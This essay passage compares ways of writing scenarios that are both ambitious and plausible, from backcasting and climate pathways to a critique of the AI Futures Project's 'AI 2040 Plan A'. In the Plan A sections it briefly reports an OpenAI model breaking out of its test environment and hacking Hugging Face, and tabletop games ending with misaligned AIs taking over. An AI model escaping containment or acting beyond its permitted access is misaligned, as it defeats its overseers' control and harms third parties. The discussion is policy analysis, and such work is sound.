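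Part of the case for viatopia is that the best futures may be a narrow target. A chart in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) shows a 20 percent risk of extinction and a further 72 percent of possible value lost because survivors build something much less good than they could have. If so, a writer who describes the ideal future today will probably get it wrong, and a society is unlikely to reach it by drifting.

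MacAskill also defines viatopia numerically. An outcome is the whole history of a society, and a "best feasible" outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a best feasible outcome. If a best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society certain to reach an outcome worth 45 is not a viatopia, but one with a 55 percent chance of 100 and a 45 percent chance of extinction is, because its expected value is 55.

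Few people would call that second society well placed. For those who reject such scoring, MacAskill offers another definition, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome. That definition would exclude this society, and so would his list of useful conditions, which includes a very low risk of catastrophe. The list is therefore a better guide than the score.

Viatopia requires much less agreement than a utopia does, but still some. Levitas, who would put care ahead of output, might question whether material wealth belongs at the top of the list. Somebody also has to judge which arguments are better before anyone can arrange a debate so that those arguments win. One reader of MacAskill's essay objected that expecting people to reach a useful consensus is itself utopian.

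Stability is the hardest item on the list. MacAskill wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures, which brings back Popper's worry about people who must protect a long project from those who change their minds. The worry is less serious here because the protected structures are meant to let people change course. But anyone who thinks the structures are wrong will find them hard to remove.

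A council considering a car-free city faces a small version of the same choice. It can leave the ban on cars undecided and forbid building on the strip of land where trams could run. But it still has to decide that the residents of 2050 should have that option, and explain this to families who need homes on that land now.

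## Can one scenario say both what is wanted and what would happen?

One scenario can be ambitious about where society ends up and credible about how it gets there, if planners can keep the choice of goal separate from the choice of route. For example, a council that keeps a strip of land free for trams is planning backwards from a future that its residents may want. Planners who work this way choose a goal because they want it, without asking whether it is likely. Then they look for a route to it and try to judge each step as critically as someone who dislikes the goal would.

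### Backcasting step by step

Energy forecasters in the 1970s mostly extended existing trends, projecting fast-growing consumption and large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins started instead from a future society that used little energy and got it from renewable sources, then worked back to the present. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, traces the method to this dispute. John B. Robinson named it "energy backcasting" in 1982 and turned Lovins's principles into a procedure. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict*, extended it to environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead.

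Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, summarize the 1990 version in six steps. In the car-free city they might look like this:

1. Determine the objectives. The council wants to know whether the city could do without private cars, and at what cost.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. There will be no private cars by 2050, and nobody's journey to the hospital may take longer than it does today.
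3. Describe the present system. Planners find out who drives, where they go and at what hours.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning whatever the council must take as given, such as population growth and the national fuel tax.
5. Undertake the scenario analysis. Planners describe a 2050 that meets the targets, then work out what must be in place at points between then and now.
6. Undertake the impact analysis. They ask who would gain, who would lose and what might go wrong. If nurses on the night shift can't get home, the planners go back and change the design.

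The fifth step gives the council deadlines. Suppose the trams must carry everyone by 2048, two years before the last car leaves. If the network takes five years to design and ten to build, design work has to start by 2033, and the land must still be empty then. The council could not learn any of this from a forecast of car ownership in 2050.

According to Quist, John Robinson wanted backcasts to show the relative feasibility of different energy futures and what each would mean for society, the environment and politics. He did not intend them as blueprints. This answers part of Popper's complaint, since planners can compare several end states without committing themselves to one.

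Later researchers added checks on the route to the vision. The Swedish researchers Höjer and Mattsson first compare the vision with the best available forecasts, and backcast only if current trends are unlikely to lead there. In the version Kishita and colleagues describe, researchers use ordinary planning if the goal is reachable without structural change. The futurist Andy Hines and his team worked backwards from scenarios for 2090 to 2060 and 2035. They then forecast from 2035 to 2060 to see whether the two accounts of 2060 were plausible together. The forecast is useful because a step can be necessary for the goal even if nobody would have a reason to take it when the time came.

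### A Danish region without fossil fuels

Damsø and colleagues tried a backcast on the Region of Zealand, 17 municipalities in eastern Denmark. Their goal was for the region to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. They ruled out imported biomass, because growing it can change land use elsewhere, and kept food production at its current level.

The region used 96 petajoules of energy in 2008. Projected demand for 2050 was 187 petajoules without intervention, but efficiency and savings could bring it down to 75. The region's renewable sources could supply 129. Leaving aside energy lost in conversion, they could therefore meet demand only if the region made at least 58 of the possible 112 petajoules of savings, or a little over half. A critic of the vision can ask whether households and firms would save that much.

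The researchers also left room for error. Their design for 2050 produces 41.6 petajoules more electricity than the region needs. The region could sell this surplus to the Copenhagen area or give up part of it to make the system more flexible.

However, the region has little formal authority over energy planning. Municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan, and calculating that there is enough wind doesn't show that they will. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, regard this as a common weakness. They find that backcasters often connect their visions only loosely to present policy, and that researchers have written much more about goals and routes than about choosing the first measures. They also note that people use backcasting because the future is uncertain, yet the method has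 no procedure for dealing with that uncertainty.

### How delay makes a goal implausible

Suppose a city wants to halve its annual greenhouse gas emissions in ten years by cutting them by the same percentage every year. It has to cut 6.7 percent a year, which leaves 0.933 of the previous year's emissions, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about one half. If the council debates for the first five years and cuts nothing, the city has only five years left to halve its emissions and has to cut 12.9 percent a year.

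| When the cuts start | Annual cut | Emissions in year ten | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6.7% | 50 | 697 |
| After five years | 12.9% | 50 | 836 |
| After five years, with the same total as starting now | 29.6% | 17 | 697 |

The last row matters for the climate because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. A city that starts late but still halves its emissions on time will have emitted a fifth more along the way. To make up for the delay, it would have to cut its emissions by almost 30 percent a year.

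Whether readers can believe these rates depends on what the city has to replace. Suppose all the emissions come from vehicles and boilers that last fifteen years, and that a fifteenth of them wear out every year. If owners replace each one with a clean version when it wears out, emissions will halve in seven and a half years. A city that starts now, with ten years left, has two and a half years to spare. A city with only five years left would cut its emissions by just a third this way, and to reach half, its residents would have to scrap another sixth of their machines while they still worked. They could do that if they tried, so the goal would still be feasible, but few informed people would believe a story in which they agreed to it.

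### Climate pathways and carbon removal

The largest test of this approach is climate policy. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. To work out how to meet these limits, researchers use integrated assessment models, computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate. A modeler sets a limit on warming or total emissions, and the computer searches for the cheapest combination of investments that stays within it. The resulting pathway is a backcast, but its dates and quantities make it easy to mistake for a forecast.

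Searching for the cheapest route to a goal can hide how hard the goal is to reach. Economists usually count future costs for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar spent fifty years from now counts as about nine cents today. If it costs $50 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide now and $300 to take a tonne out of the air in fifty years, the future removal counts as only $26, so the cheapest route is to emit the tonne now and remove it later. Unless the modeler limits removal, the model will produce a pathway in which people cut emissions slowly now and their grandchildren remove the carbon dioxide.

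In 2016, the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters criticized this reliance on carbon dioxide removal in the journal Science. Most scenarios for staying below 2°C included large amounts of it, typically by growing crops, burning them in power plants and burying the carbon dioxide. Nobody had done this at near the necessary scale. If it failed, the extra emissions would already be in the air, and the people who had emitted least would suffer most. Anderson and Peters called relying on removal a high-stakes gamble and urged governments to plan as if it would not work at scale.

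Their criticism shows how a realistic route can still contain a wish. The modelers had fixed the goal and constrained most of the steps with data. The remaining implausibility was in the one step with hardly any data.

Modelers replied that a pathway shows what would meet a limit and doesn't predict that anyone will follow it. They also pointed out that without carbon removal, emissions would have to be cut faster, which is no easier to believe, and they ran the models again with less removal. In 2018 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues found that changes in lifestyle, faster electrification and deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases would greatly reduce the need for removal but not end it. The same year, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a scenario that meets the 1.5°C limit without any plants that capture and bury carbon. In it, the world's energy use falls by about 40 percent by 2050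 while living standards rise.

These replies are fair, and they help a reader decide whether vast new carbon storage or a 40 percent fall in energy use is easier to believe. But the second set of studies didn't make the goal plausible, because a reader who doubts both assumptions has no third route.

### The Hamburg assessments

The *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* (2021), from the CLICCS research cluster at the University of Hamburg, assesses what society is likely to do. It examines whether the world could plausibly reach deep decarbonization, or net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, by 2050. CLICCS counts a future as plausible if it expects that future to unfold "with appreciable probability", given the evidence. This is stricter than Voros's use of the word, because a credible causal story isn't enough.

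CLICCS also separates plausibility from feasibility. Researchers who study feasibility look for barriers, such as public opposition or weak institutions, while the Hamburg group also asks what would lead a society to overcome them. Rebuilding an energy system takes strong political will, which can be missing even when nobody opposes the change. The group describes its work as analytical and says it isn't trying to shape the future.

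Its researchers chose ten "social drivers" that could speed up or slow down decarbonization. For each one, they studied the conditions that help or hinder it, where it was heading, and what resources people could use to strengthen it. They repeated the exercise for CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* (2023).

| Social driver | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate governance, transnational initiatives, regulation, litigation, fossil-fuel divestment, knowledge production | Supports decarbonization, but too weakly | Supports decarbonization, but too weakly |
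| Climate protests and social movements | Unclear | Supports decarbonization, but too weakly |
| Journalism and other media | Unclear | Works in both directions |
| Corporate responses, consumption patterns | Works against it | Works against it |

In 2021 the group concluded that deep decarbonization by 2050 was not plausible unless these drivers became radically stronger. It also found some evidence against large-scale carbon removal. Combining these judgments with estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, it concluded that warming below about 1.7°C in 2100 was implausible. It also judged warming above about 4.9°C implausible, partly because clean energy was getting cheaper and the amount of coal that companies can mine is limited.

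The 2023 assessment reached similar conclusions. It added that governments had spent pandemic recovery money in ways that locked in fossil fuels. It also examined six physical processes, including polar ice sheet melt and permafrost thaw, and found that they made the temperature goals at most moderately harder to reach. It judged that meeting the 1.5°C goal was not plausible, but that holding warming well below 2°C could become plausible if governments closed the gaps in ambition, implementation and knowledge. CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2024* (2024) found no overall shift.

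The group was right about the 1.5°C limit several years before the United Nations gave it up as a ceiling. This supports studying what pushes people to act as well as what engineers could build. But it is one correct judgment about a slow process, and "appreciable" isn't a number, so nobody can score the group as Tetlock scored his forecasters. The judgment also depends partly on its readers, since someone deciding whether to join a climate protest is part of one of the ten drivers. The group stresses that people can always depart from the expected course.

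*Climate futures* (Neigenfind, 2026) is an interview with two of the cluster's speakers about its new phase, whose questions include which climate futures are desirable and which are feasible. So the group, which at first left wishes out, has started to study them too.

### Where the 1.5°C limit stands

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' plans with the Paris goals every year. Dawn reported in November 2025 that UNEP had concluded the world would exceed 1.5°C, at least temporarily. According to Eos, UNEP first called staying below 1.5°C impossible, rather than unlikely, in a September 2026 report on limiting that overshoot.

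For UNEP's annual assessment, which followed in October, researchers limited what a pathway could include. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the assessment, explains that near-term growth in underground carbon storage and in wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric power had to match current trends and planned projects. Other limits protect food supplies and biodiversity. Under these rules, no pathway stays below 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the best one peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then has roughly an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

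According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, emissions on this pathway fall 18 percent below their 2025 level by 2030, 45 percent by 2035 and 69 percent by 2040. The cuts average about 3.9 percent a year until 2030, 7.7 percent a year from 2030 to 2035, and 10.8 percent a year from 2035 to 2040. Since 2016, emissions have grown by an average of 0.8 percent a year. If governments kept all their new pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 percent by 2035. Under current policies, warming would reach about 2.8°C by 2100.

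The new pathway relies heavily on removing carbon dioxide, because ending emissions alone can't bring temperatures back down. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that people would have to remove it on an enormous scale while also cutting emissions fast. Anderson and Peters distrusted removal on that scale, and the Hamburg group's 2021 range doesn't extend down to 1.5°C in 2100. So UNEP's pathway is possible and perhaps feasible, but its plausibility is still disputed.

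The benchmark has also changed. By 2035, governments' pledges would leave emissions 16 billion tonnes above the new pathway. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the previous year's pathway, in which cuts began in 2020. Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress, because earlier delay had put the old pathway out of reach and UNEP had to adopt a worse one.

UN officials described the result in ways that seem to conflict. The headline of *Climate* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, calls the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable". Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, told journalists that it "is still the goal" and that the world must now approach it from above. The headline is right that warming will pass 1.5°C, and Andersen is right that people can still want to return to it. Mixing the prediction with the goal has a drawback, though. Climate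 Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticizes UNEP's September report for explaining the problem at length while barely mentioning a phase-out of fossil fuels.

### A workshop on open AI

Climate researchers agree on what they are measuring, but backcasting is harder when people share a hope they haven't defined. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that Smith, Patel and colleagues held on openness in AI, meaning how much of the model, code and training data developers should publish. Seventy-five people from universities, companies, charities and governments registered.

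On the second day, groups of seven to nine people imagined the world they wanted to live in ten years later and AI's role in it. They then worked backward to the forms of openness that could bring it about, proposed actions, and listed the research still missing. The organizers chose not to seek consensus, because they thought it would push minority views aside.

The groups' visions had a lot in common. Participants wanted shared prosperity, more democratic control of technology, a healthy environment and AI that people develop as a common resource. The groups differed when they turned to actions. One group wrote that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory" but also that systems should be "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". The proposals included both a legal safe harbor for developers who release open models and liability for foreseeable harm.

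The participants left four questions open:

- Is openness valuable in itself, or only when it leads to something else, such as fairness?
- Is it enough to publish more models, or do people also need the skills and computing power to use them?
- Should the law require openness, or allow exceptions for safety, privacy and consent?
- Does openness spread power by itself, or does that depend on who builds and governs the systems?

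The participants probably agreed on the vision because it was vague enough for everyone to read their own priorities into it. Working backward from it revealed conflicts that the vision had hidden, which is a good reason to backcast even when nobody expects to carry out the plan. However, the published list of actions has no dates or costs, so it doesn't show which measure has to come first or whether ten years would be enough. The participants were mostly based in the United States, and 41 of the 75 worked at universities. People outside that group might not share the vision.

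### What separating the goal from the route can do

One scenario can state both a wish and an expectation if its author attaches them to different claims. "The city should have no private cars by 2050" is a wish. "If design work starts by 2033, the trams can be ready by 2048" is a claim about the world that an engineer can check, even one who dislikes trams. "The parking policy has a 5 percent chance of surviving until then" is a forecast. UNEP separates the wish from the expectation by drawing one line for the emissions that current policies lead to and another for the emissions that the goal requires. Readers can see the gap between them without guessing which line UNEP expects.

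What is wanted is harder to separate from what would happen along the route to a fixed goal. An author who has to reach that goal will be tempted to put the most hopeful assumption wherever it is hardest to check. One test is whether the author would accept the same step in a story with an unwelcome ending. A modeler who thinks companies will bury billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year when this makes the 1.5°C goal reachable should expect the same, at the same prices, in a scenario where warming reaches 2.5°C. Another test is to run the route through several explorative scenarios, such as ones where fuel is cheap or a hostile party wins control of parliament. Kok (2011) credits backcasters in particular with trying to combine goal-based and explorative scenarios. Scenario scrutiny tests a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it works, so every step has to be plausible.

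A credible route to a goal leaves open whether the goal is good, who should choose it, and whether anyone will take the route.

But a backcast gives readers dates by which they can tell whether the plan is failing. If 2033 passes and nobody has started designing the trams, supporters of the car-free city will have to postpone the ban, let some journeys to the hospital take longer, or give up the goal.

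## A test case: the AI 2040 "Plan A" scenario

Climate researchers work backwards from a limit that governments have already agreed on. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, published a route to delaying superintelligence, a goal that governments had not agreed on. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast a race to build superintelligence that ends in human extinction or permanent rule by a few people, and critics complained that it gave readers nothing practical to aim for. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040*, the post that launched the scenario, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for".

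The AI 2040 "Plan A" scenario aims to be both ambitious and credible. It also includes its own odds, which few hopeful visions of the future do. Critics responded within days.

### Eleven years of slowing down

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a guide for company executives, summarizes the scenario's yearly chapters. The scenario assumes that companies would build superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2028, AI dominates the American presidential election. In 2029, the president proposes ending the race to superintelligence, and China's leaders accept because they fear unrest, job losses, and what the United States might do to them if it got there first. Most other countries join.

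Companies stop training new AI systems for a while. When they resume, they go more slowly and publish nearly all their research, so firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. By 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and governments keep it at that level while researchers, most of them AIs, work out how to make stronger systems trustworthy. In 2040 people hand so much over to AI that they can no longer shut it down.

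Plan A is slow only compared with the alternative. The American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, rather than the usual 3 percent or so, and AIs and robots do about 85 percent of all work by value in 2035. "AI 2040" describes the plan as the least bad one its authors know of.

AI 2040 compares Plan A with four other plans. In Plan D, American companies race at full speed. In Plan C, the leading company gives up a few months of its lead to work on safety. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI program to gain time, and in Plan S, the world stops developing more capable AI indefinitely.

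### Which parts are wishes

Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how it combines hope and realism. America has unusual foresight and "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally and thwarts America when doing so benefits them. China's agreement therefore has to be believable, and Alexander writes that the team spent more time justifying it than almost anything else.

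Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, put the rule differently in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said that the main recommendations are recommendations and that everything else is by default a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. Sorted that way, the story looks roughly like this:

| Event in the story | What the authors are doing |
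|---|---|
| The United States proposes a deal in 2029 | Recommending |
| China accepts | Predicting |
| Companies publish their research and progress slows | Recommending |
| The economy grows by 50 percent in a year | Predicting |
| Americans receive a dividend from the new wealth | Recommending |
| Foreigners receive a much smaller one | Predicting |

The dividend shows how utopian and plausible elements can mix in a single policy. In the story, companies pay fees for computing power and robots, and the American government shares out most of the money. Each American adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035. People elsewhere get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in the same years, so the American payment goes from about 38 times as large to about 111 times as large. Plan A calls this "a concession to political reality". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors recommend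 a dividend that includes some foreign aid, then asked how much aid a real government would give. He would give more and, in the long run, make the payments equal.

So Alexander's version of the rule is too simple. In the story, America makes a choice that the authors consider unfair but included because they expected it. A reader who treated the story as a wish list would conclude that the authors want an American to receive over a hundred times as much as anyone outside America.

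Realism also limits the recommendations. Kokotajlo said the team avoided demands such as "do everything we say forever", because no government would agree to them, and kept to measures they could imagine politicians adopting. Among those, they chose the ones they thought best rather than the ones they thought most likely. This rule is workable for writers who want both ambition and credibility, but they still have to decide what is credible enough.

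### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote a story rather than a conventional policy paper partly to test its own proposals. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, written while the scenario was in progress, recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an action that would serve them better.

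Many proposals fail this test, in their view. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may find, when they try to write the scene, that they had nothing in mind beyond approving of democracy. Someone who wants to retrain workers is assuming that displaced people will find new jobs, as they did in earlier waves of automation. If the AI in the story can do all office work, the writer has to name the new jobs and explain why AI doesn't take those too. People who want to beat China to AGI have to say what the United States would do with a one-year lead. A writer who proposes a treaty may forget that each country will look for ways to cheat.

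"Plan A" cites a law making AI companies liable for harm as an example of a proposal that misses the main problem. Suppose a company suspects that its best system is unsafe, but a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company will lose its lead if it stops and may lose control of the system if it continues. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. "Plan A" concedes that supporters of liability may be worried about a different danger, or may intend the law as one measure among many.

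The method also helped them find a mistake of their own. They wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. Then they noticed that a dependable agreement would be much harder without technology to check that both sides were keeping it, and much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story. This also changed what they recommend that governments do today, just as working backwards from 2048 shows when the car-free city needs to start designing trams.

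Passing the test proves little by itself. The authors compare it to asking a construction firm for a blueprint and a cost estimate, which it must supply but which don't entitle it to the contract. They also admit four costs:

- Readers can't see which steps the authors are confident about or which details matter, and nobody writes "then, with 38% probability" in the middle of a story.
- A scenario takes much longer to read than a list of principles, which busy officials would prefer.
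- Writing out the details can make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped.
- Planners may fix on one future and neglect policies that would work in many.

They think the last one is perhaps the biggest risk. Footnotes and supplements help with the first, and in September they added a one-page summary for policymakers.

A harder test is to let other people play the characters. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 tabletop games in which players act as presidents, companies and AI systems. Most began with the race already under way and ended with AIs that could easily take over if they wanted to. About ten began with the two countries already informally agreed on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But because the players started with an agreement, these games are no evidence that real leaders would reach one. The other games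 are more informative about that. In a number of them, players acting as heads of state reversed course after an incident such as an AI escaping, and cooperated to shut everything down, usually too late.

Planners also have to accept the results of their war games. In Lawfare's interview, Kokotajlo describes how Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north and wrecked it. His colleagues dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming. The Americans did know, and in the real battle they did much the same thing.

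### How likely the authors think it is

None of the authors expects Plan A to happen. In a supplement comparing the plans, five of the six gave odds ranging from 3 to 15 percent, and Hamamoto found the same range there in October 2026. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in late July, gives 5 to 20 percent, but that covers Plan A "or something like it", so 3 to 15 percent is the better estimate for the plan itself.

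All five authors originally rated Plan D, the full-speed race, the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 percent. By Lawfare's recording on August 3, one of them, Kokotajlo, had cut his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent and raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent. The host connected the change to a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

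The plan can be plausible in the sense that futures researchers use even if its odds are low, just as the car-free city has a credible story and about a 5 percent chance. It can also still be worth pursuing. Eli Lifland, who wrote the supplement, estimates a 42 percent chance of a great future if governments try Plan A from 2029 and 10 percent if they race. On his figures, advocates who shifted one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by about a third of a point. He calls the estimates rough best guesses and is much surer of the ranking of the plans than of the numbers.

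With a 15 percent chance of adoption and a 42 percent chance of success once adopted, Plan A has about a 6 percent chance of being both adopted and successful. AI 2040 also gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

### Can readers tell hope from expectation?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised the team on drafts, published his objections at its invitation. He calls the scenario an optimistic forecast, which shows how the details of a good future might fit together but not which of them the authors want. His main example is the handover to AI in 2040. Readers can't tell from the story whether the authors chose it because it is the best outcome they can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or simply one that people would easily accept. Ngo would want a far slower handover, because most people could not understand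 and consent to such a change in two or three years.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the authors would also prefer a slower scenario. Alexander adds that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover only "for narrative flow". He thinks that if the trusted AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time. The date in the title is therefore one of the parts of the scenario the authors are least committed to, though it is the part most people will remember.

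Ngo had advised them to remove every date after the deal. Mowshowitz replies that critics would have mocked the lack of dates, and that a writer has to pick some point in the range of possible futures. He has a good case for the early dates, which let readers check whether the plan is on schedule. His case is weaker for 2040, because by then the pace is supposed to depend on research results and voters' decisions that nobody can foresee.

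Ngo's deeper worry is political. Plan A's authors had to choose how optimistic to be, and they chose a world that packs about five centuries of scientific progress into five years, which Ngo doubts anyone wants. He argues that if even people worried about AI describe that as the slow option, they help make anything slower look unrealistic. Critics of plausibility-first writing say much the same about Shell's scenarios. The complaint is fair here too, because an official who reads only the headline won't learn that the authors would like to go slower.

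Séb Krier, the AI policy researcher who favors trial and error, objects to the scenario format itself. In his view, scenarios fix certain assumptions, so readers have to argue within the authors' framework. He also thinks they mix description, prediction and norms in one story, whose detail creates a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes the point about mixing: "we do wish we could have done better here." The authors had written a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", partly to separate the three, but they consider the difficulty inherent in the format. They still prefer scenarios because most AI policy papers let their writers avoid making any real claims about the future.

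They answer the charge of false coherence by saying that a coherent scenario is very hard to write. They often found that two ideas they liked contradicted each other, and had to drop one. Exposing such contradictions is a real benefit of the method, but internal consistency is a weak test. Shell's planners learned this in 1971, when they wrote four scenarios that were consistent but useless. Krier also thinks that a plan this detailed leaves too little room to learn by doing. The authors reply that the plan gives ten more years for learning. Hamamoto notes that they later softened the tone of their response and withdrew two claims.

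The mixing seems easier to fix than "Plan A" suggests. "Plan A" labels the foreigners' dividend as a concession in the text itself. It could have labeled the pace of growth and the date of the handover there too, since a separate supplement helps only the readers who open it.

Some readers disliked the vision itself. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that many were "really freaked out by the crazy transhumanist ending", a reaction Yudkowsky would have expected. Part of Kokotajlo wishes the team had left the ending out. The team had already moved its most speculative material, such as how to divide up galaxies, to an epilogue and a supplement to avoid putting off officials in Washington. But he also thinks readers are right to be alarmed and should work out what they would like better.

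### The premise and the politics

Some critics reject the scenario's premise. The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that the whole scenario seemed so implausible to him that he didn't know where to begin. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be almost all-powerful and people like him who don't, with each side baffled by the other. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is coming soon, but he agrees that anyone who doubts this should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

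This disagreement is about the problem the plan is meant to solve, so better writing can't settle it. A reader can still judge whether the rest of the plan follows from the premise. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, has no settled view on how hard AI is to control or how far it can replace human workers. But when he accepted the scenario's assumptions, he was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in its conclusions.

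James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a similar complaint to Lee's, but about economic growth. He doubts there is any realistic scenario with 50 percent growth in one year "that isn't really science fantasy". Mowshowitz also finds the scenario's projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan would still work if the effects were much smaller. That seems right for the deal with China, which rests on fear of losing control, but not for the million-dollar dividend, which depends on the growth.

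The politics drew the most detailed attack, from the newsletter writer Dave Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that authors who claim to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change it depends on. The two governments may both fear runaway AI and still have no deal that both would accept. To attract China, Plan A gives it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

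The assumption is easier to defend on the American side than on the Chinese one. A recommendation to a government describes what happens if the government follows it, just as a plan for the car-free city describes what happens if the council adopts it. But power in America is divided. Companies own the data centers, Congress passes the laws, and courts can overturn them. A president who finds the story feasible can't assume the others will cooperate, and a member of Congress can assume even less.

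China's agreement is a prediction by the authors' own rule, so Friedman's argument applies to it in full. Kokotajlo partly answers this by saying that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout, and that China probably gets many of the algorithms already because security at American companies is poor. This makes the American concession smaller, but it doesn't explain why the Communist Party would let foreign inspectors and the public see into its AI projects, an idea Krier also finds absurd.

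Kokotajlo's more general reply is that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed things. He points to decisions that completely reversed what the same people had said two years earlier. Those reversals are a good reason not to rule Plan A out, but they aren't evidence for it, because its authors can't foresee the politics of 2029 any better than their critics can.

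### When many unlikely things must go right

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out", and took this to mean that the plan was unrealistic. He then decided that it showed how hard the problem is, and that Plan A is the best plan available. Mowshowitz points out that any true history of the next fourteen years will also contain many unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less likely.

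Mowshowitz's point applies to details that could easily have gone another way, such as the year the economy takes off, but not to steps the plan requires. Kokotajlo names three required steps that seem unlikely to him: a major deal with China, a serious slowdown by the companies, and the publication of nearly all research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 40 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 6 percent. But a government frightened enough to take one step is more likely to take the next. If the second and third each have a 60 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 14 percent. Both results fall within the authors' range, so most of their disagreement could be about how much each step raises the chance of the next.

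The objection is also weaker if part of the plan is worth having. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, thinks that Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation and that similar proposals would still be good.

The tabletop games give some reason for doubt. In roughly two of them, players restricted computing power severely but did not open up the research. After several years they had made little progress on safety, and then a new administration lifted the restrictions and misaligned AIs took over. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has a related worry about "dry tinder". If countries keep building data centers during a slowdown and the deal then fails, the race restarts with far more computing power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a hundred times as much computing power would speed up research perhaps tenfold. Plan A calls for building the new data centers so that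 either country can destroy them if the deal breaks down.

Adopting only part of Plan A can be worse than adopting none of it, which is an instance of Lipsey and Lancaster's problem of the second best. A slowdown without openness, or without a way to undo it, resembles banning cars before the trams run. Readers who like the vision need to know which pieces are safe to adopt separately, and "AI 2040" lists some, such as protecting whistleblowers and tracking where AI chips go.

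Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, doubts the plan would work as written. He values it because he thinks an attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut AI development down completely, though that isn't the plan's intended purpose. He also calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. In the AI Futures Project's forum discussion, Kokotajlo's team agrees that a shutdown might even be better than Plan A. The team recommends Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown agreement to collapse eventually, after years in which safety research had less to work with.

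### What has happened since

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to slow the automation of AI research. Kokotajlo says that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the industry should slow its gains. Both proposals resemble part of Plan A, but nobody has shown that the scenario prompted either. The Hugging Face incident happened in the same month as the scenario's release, and Hamamoto counts it among the triggers of Amodei's essay.

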